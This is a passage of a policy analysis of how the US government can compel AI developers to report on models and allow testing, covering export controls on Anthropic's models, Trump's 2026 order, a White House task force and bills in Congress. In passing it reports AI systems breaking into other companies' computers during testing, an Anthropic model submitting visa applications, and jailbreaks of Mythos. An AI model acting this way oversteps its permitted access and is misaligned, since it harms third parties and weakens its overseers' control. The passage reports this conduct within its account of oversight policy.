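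Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* notes that many people had criticized Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to obtain test results, and argues that the next administration could have revised or dropped provisions like this without repealing his whole order. Because separate offices handled the reports and the tests, ending the reports did not require ending the tests. A single office that did both might have been harder to defend, though this is speculation.

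Each office also had skills the other lacked. BIS had long experience with compulsory surveys and confidential business information, and the institute had people who could test a model. The institute's limited role matched SIIA's view that outside evaluators usually can't judge whether a model is fit for release. But that view doesn't explain why no one in the government could make that decision when a company chose badly.

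### Reasons to join them

Because the work was divided, the two Commerce Department offices might ask companies for similar information using different definitions, a mismatch that the Center for Data Innovation had asked BIS to fix. A company that signed an agreement might have explained the same model to both offices without either knowing what the other had heard. SIIA, also worried about overlapping requests from abroad, asked BIS to adapt its rule to the European Union's planned code of practice and the work of other countries' AI safety institutes.

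A more serious problem was that the answers would go to the office with less expertise in AI. MIRI reminded BIS that it would need people with the right security knowledge to assess what it collected. SIIA wrote that the science of testing for dangerous abilities was at an early stage, so BIS would have to keep revising its questions.

METR found a mistake in the proposed rule, which asked companies to describe what they had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests." If a test measures how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety." BIS had copied the phrase from Biden's order, but the institute's testers would probably have noticed the mistake.

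BIS would have had the same difficulty with the answers. In testing o1, the institute allowed ten attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A company that allowed its model only one attempt could truthfully report a lower score. An experienced tester would ask how many attempts the model had, but a survey analyst might not.

Bullock expected BIS to develop this expertise as it collected reports, and he considered that an advantage of the rule. The expertise would have helped the government in the long run, but BIS would have been building the department's second group of AI specialists, and the institute would have had no guaranteed access to what they learned.

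The institute could test a model before its release only if the company agreed. Bullock wrote that voluntary commitments obliged companies to share only "whatever information they want to share, whenever they want to share it." The institute's first two agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not the companies the government knew least about. By October 2024, METR had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1-preview, and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in partnership with the developers before the models' release. The institute's tests added the government's expertise, but a company like Larkmoor, which had done little testing of its own, could decline them.

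Written rules for sharing information, as IAPS and METR proposed, would have dealt with much of the duplication and some of the shortage of expertise. They would not have helped with Larkmoor, and neither would merging the offices under the existing laws, because the merged office would still have had no clear power to order a test.

On December 19, 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* with four colleagues from both sides of the chamber. They cited testimony that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from the most advanced models. The bill proposed a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which would set reporting procedures, design an evaluation for models and review them before release.

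The senators' bill also addressed the division of expertise by requiring BIS, NIST and six other named agencies to each lend the new office at least one employee for a year or more. The office's own staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The office would have concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill covered general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and were available to American users.

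Larkmoor's chatbot would have met that definition, so the company could no longer have avoided a government review by declining an invitation. But developers would have dealt with an office that had enforcement powers, and might have told its staff less than they told the institute. Congress did not have to consider that drawback, because the bill lapsed when the congressional term ended, two weeks after Romney introduced it.

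## What can the federal government compel from AI developers now?

The two federal powers that matter most to AI developers in December 2026 belong to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It can make a company answer questions under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and it can require an export license before foreigners access the company's technology. No federal statute requires developers to report regularly on their models or let the government test them. The Trump administration has asked for both anyway, and companies weigh those requests knowing what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026.

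### The voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark, meaning a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model." The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

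- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"; and
- help the government choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to trusted partners rather than the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, the government would get access on August 2 at the earliest. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

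The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) lead this work. The NSA's director decides which models are covered. The three departments must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, and several other offices on the benchmark and the framework. The NSA's director must consult a shorter list of offices about a particular model, and Commerce is not on it. The order does not mention BIS. Commerce has a smaller role than Biden gave it in 2024.

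The review is narrower than Biden's reporting duty because it concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks would not be covered. But Trump's agencies are to judge a model by what it can do, whereas BIS relied on the amount of computation used in training. The benchmark can therefore identify a dangerous model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company can calculate its own operations, but because the test is classified, it has to ask the government whether the review applies.

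Trump cited no statute that would require companies to take part, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss risks if major developers declined to join, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the testers had too little time. It also noted that companies that joined might face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

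### An unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported the news on August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during testing. The official did not say what the government would measure or how it would report results. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) emphasized that officials were inviting the developers to take part, not compelling them.

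The White House does not appear to have published the framework. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote in Lawfare in October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, Conner 2026). Such a restriction could affect Britain, whose AI institute tested Claude and o1 alongside the American one in 2024.

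Some secrecy is reasonable, since published tests could show attackers what the NSA considers most dangerous. That does not justify hiding the procedure or the rules for becoming a trusted partner, which determine who gets a powerful model first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommended that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. It also objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed that government-funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, with cleared federal agencies still making the final decision.

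### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter. Most export rules apply to everyone who trades in a listed product, but in an is-informed letter the department privately tells one company that it needs a license for transactions the published rules would otherwise allow. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), an article on the national security law website Just Security.

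Lutnick required a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access the two models. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The letter did not bar Americans, but Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

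Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The company understood the concern to be a reported way to get around the models' safeguards, and it called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. Three days later, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) described a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

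On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The shutdown lasted 18 days in all, according to Rasser (2026), *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in BIS's export regulations, lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported capabilities gave that risk a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using the rule, which names particular countries, to restrict foreigners everywhere.

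The hardest part to defend is the claim that using a model over the internet is an export. When a customer in Canada asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its servers and only the answer crosses the border. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had it. The government's best reply is probably that an answer can itself be dangerous technology, such as working code for an attack. But Lutnick restricted all use of the models by foreigners, including harmless questions.

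One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. Such cases are difficult because plaintiffs have fewer arguments than they would against an ordinary regulation. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. Lutnick's partial retreat may also have left the court with less to decide.

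### How export controls differ from section 705

BIS could not have used a survey to do what Lutnick did with one letter. The table compares the two.

| | Survey under section 705 | Is-informed letter |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Answer BIS's questions | Get a license before the transfers that BIS names |
| Effect on a release | None | Stops access by foreigners, and in June 2026 stopped it for everyone |
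| Review outside the Commerce Department | The White House budget office reviews the questions | None required |
| Maximum criminal penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Duration of the power | Most of the Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it | No expiry date |

Each power is also limited by its purpose. A survey has to serve the national defense, while export controls cover what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. In principle, BIS could not use export controls against a developer that served and employed only Americans, however dangerous its model was. It would also have trouble using them against a company that published its model's weights.

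Few leading developers could avoid export controls that way, because they sell worldwide and employ many foreign researchers. A license requirement therefore gives BIS strong bargaining power over them. BIS can refuse a license or attach conditions to it, so it could in theory make a company's foreign sales depend on handing over test results or letting government staff run their own tests. Such conditions would indirectly give BIS much of the authority that section 705 doesn't clearly provide. No court has decided whether they would be lawful for an AI model.

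However, export controls are a poor way to learn about a danger. In the hypothetical case of Larkmoor, the company that never tested its chatbot's hacking ability, a letter like Lutnick's could have cut off foreign users after the release. But officials would first have needed a reason to send the letter, and they would not have found one in Larkmoor's survey answers.

In Anthropic's case, the source of the department's information is unclear. Before a House committee in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the letter was "based on our evaluation of the risks," not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was the job of another part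 of the Commerce Department, CAISI.

Kessler did not say that CAISI had assessed these two models for the letter. But his answer suggests that the center's test findings could lead to an export restriction, which matters to any company deciding whether to give the center early access. BIS also acted without State, Defense and Energy, the departments that normally review export licenses. Kessler said that letters of this kind do not need their formal approval.

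### Is the review a license in practice?

Conner made his fullest argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one," he wrote. Under a licensing system, the government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it first and when the company may release it to the public. In his view, the administration was deciding all of this without a statute from Congress and largely in secret.

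Conner concluded that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. His best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced the model but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to offer the model to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

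He accepted that the action against Anthropic's models might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. But he worried that a president could abuse unpublished rules by approving a favored company's model and holding back its competitor's, or by giving one political party early access before an election. He wanted Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the decision.

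Conner's criticism has support on the political right, where the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, had come to the same view in June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order was "really establishing" an involuntary preapproval regime, and cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics approved of the voluntary design. But in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he warned on the day Trump signed the order that it could become a gatekeeping regime that favored established companies.

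The administration describes the arrangement as cooperation. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry." In September Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Kessler was blunter at the July hearing when Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order.

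Kessler's answer supports Conner more than Huston. A program is hard to call voluntary when the official who issues export licenses mentions licensing as the alternative. But Conner went too far in calling Lutnick's June letter a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. Section 3(c) only specifies that section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing. It does not affect other laws, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The letter rested on export law, so it was consistent with the order's wording even if it undermined the promise that most readers took from it.

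The system also differs from a license. A developer that skips the review breaks no law and can release its model in the United States, whereas a licensing statute would make that release illegal. A statute would normally also give the developer published standards and a way to appeal. The public evidence of the system's force is one restriction on Anthropic and one delay of about 12 days for OpenAI. A developer with customers abroad, however, probably faces nearly the same choice as it would under a license, with fewer protections. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts."

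### Demands for reports

The administration has also begun to demand reports. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump has called it "morally binding."

In October, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, went further and told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products, after an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The four officials who lead the task force warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to build a system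 through which companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. It has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

In an interview a day later, first reported in The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, Michael was asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He said they were, citing earlier limits on exporting encryption, and also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports that he gave Anthropic as the example. Michael said the company had refused to pull back a model after the government found that someone had jailbroken it, and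 that it was under export controls within two hours.

Michael described what happened to a company that said no, whereas Kessler described an assessment of the risks of spreading the model. Both accounts could be true if officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model because of the risk and used the letter when it refused. The difference could matter in court, because export law lets the Commerce Department restrict a technology because of a danger to national security, and failing to file a report with a task force is not in itself such a danger. A company that received a letter after ignoring the task force could quote Michael's remarks as evidence that the government was punishing it. Michael also works for the Pentagon, so he would have to persuade the Commerce Department to act.

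The task force is asking for something more useful than BIS's unfinished 2024 rule would have required, because the rule included no duty to report an accident or a sudden discovery. The rule was better designed in almost every other respect, with fixed thresholds and deadlines. Section 705 would also have kept companies' answers confidential, a protection that reports volunteered to the Pentagon do not have. The administration could lawfully get the same reports by having BIS send a survey on incidents under section 705, but it does not appear to have done so.

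The task force has since also demanded that leading developers hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer newsletter by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026). Section 705 would not clearly support this demand either, since hiring an auditor goes beyond answering a question.

### The Pentagon's threat

In February 2026, months before Lutnick's letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. He does not appear to have said publicly which title of the Act he would use.

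Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would not have given the Pentagon Anthropic's product, so the natural choice was Title I, which lets an agency require suppliers to fill its orders first. But the rules on such orders let a supplier refuse a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that those terms included its limits on how customers use its models. The Pentagon could have replied that a supplier should not be able to defeat the Act by writing restrictions into its contracts.

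Hegseth does not seem to have carried out the threat. Instead, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" that month, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems, and the two sides went to court over it. Conner noted that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. In October, Michael said Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

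The two actions serve different purposes and rest on different laws. The government used the supply chain label to refuse to buy from a company, and the June letter to limit whom the company could sell to. The letter followed the label so soon that some people suspected officials were singling Anthropic out, Just Security reported. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against that, though OpenAI accepted them at the government's request and never received a public order.

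### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing this improvised system with a statute. By early December there were three main proposals, and under each of them a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. They divide the work differently:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
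|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who could require information | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, as a condition of approval | Commerce Department, with evaluators inside the companies |
| Who would test | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators |
| Approval needed before release | No | Yes | Models must meet government standards, and the secretary could block them |
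| Reports and tests in one office | No | No | Largely yes |

The FRONTIER Act was the first of these to appear, in July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft by Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who questioned Raimondo about the Defense Production Act in 2024. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version would have made developers publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. The secretary could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Independent organizations would have examined the safety practices of only the very largest developers, while others would have needed certification that they followed the framework they had chosen. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version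 as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Trahan's July text also addressed whether fine-tuning counts toward the compute threshold, a question BIS had left open in 2024. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, "counting the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification." A developer would therefore have counted fine-tuning too, at least if it changed the model substantially. But the threshold is the same one Biden chose in 2023, and many of today's strongest models fall below it.

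The MONITOR Act from Schiff, a California Democrat, would create a license by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That fairly describes the government's role, but the act would also give developers a legal process. Independent organizations would do the testing, and the regulator would base its decisions on their results. The regulator's position would resemble that of BIS under its proposed rule, except that developers seeking approval would have to undergo testing.

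The SAFE AI Act comes closest to joining the two halves of Biden's arrangement, compulsory reporting and voluntary testing. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies without needing an invitation, and would test models before the companies used them, even internally. They would also see what the companies' own staff had failed to test. CAISI could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Companies may become less candid as a result, as they might have under Senator Mitt Romney's 2024 bill.

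Independent organizations would avoid some of that difficulty, but they would have a reason to be lenient if developers paid them for the examinations. They would also lack the classified knowledge that made the NSA's experts useful in testing o1, unless the government shared it with them.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. The commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other provisions would take 18 months. Any proposal Congress has not passed by early January will lapse at the end of the term, as Romney's did, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control.

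### State reporting laws

For now, the only statutes that require developers to report regularly on AI safety are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither law sets up a state program to test models. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) listed three state laws on leading developers among those at risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft bill the best federal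 framework yet proposed but thought this provision made it harmful on balance. Congress has not passed it, and none of the three newer proposals would override stronger state laws.
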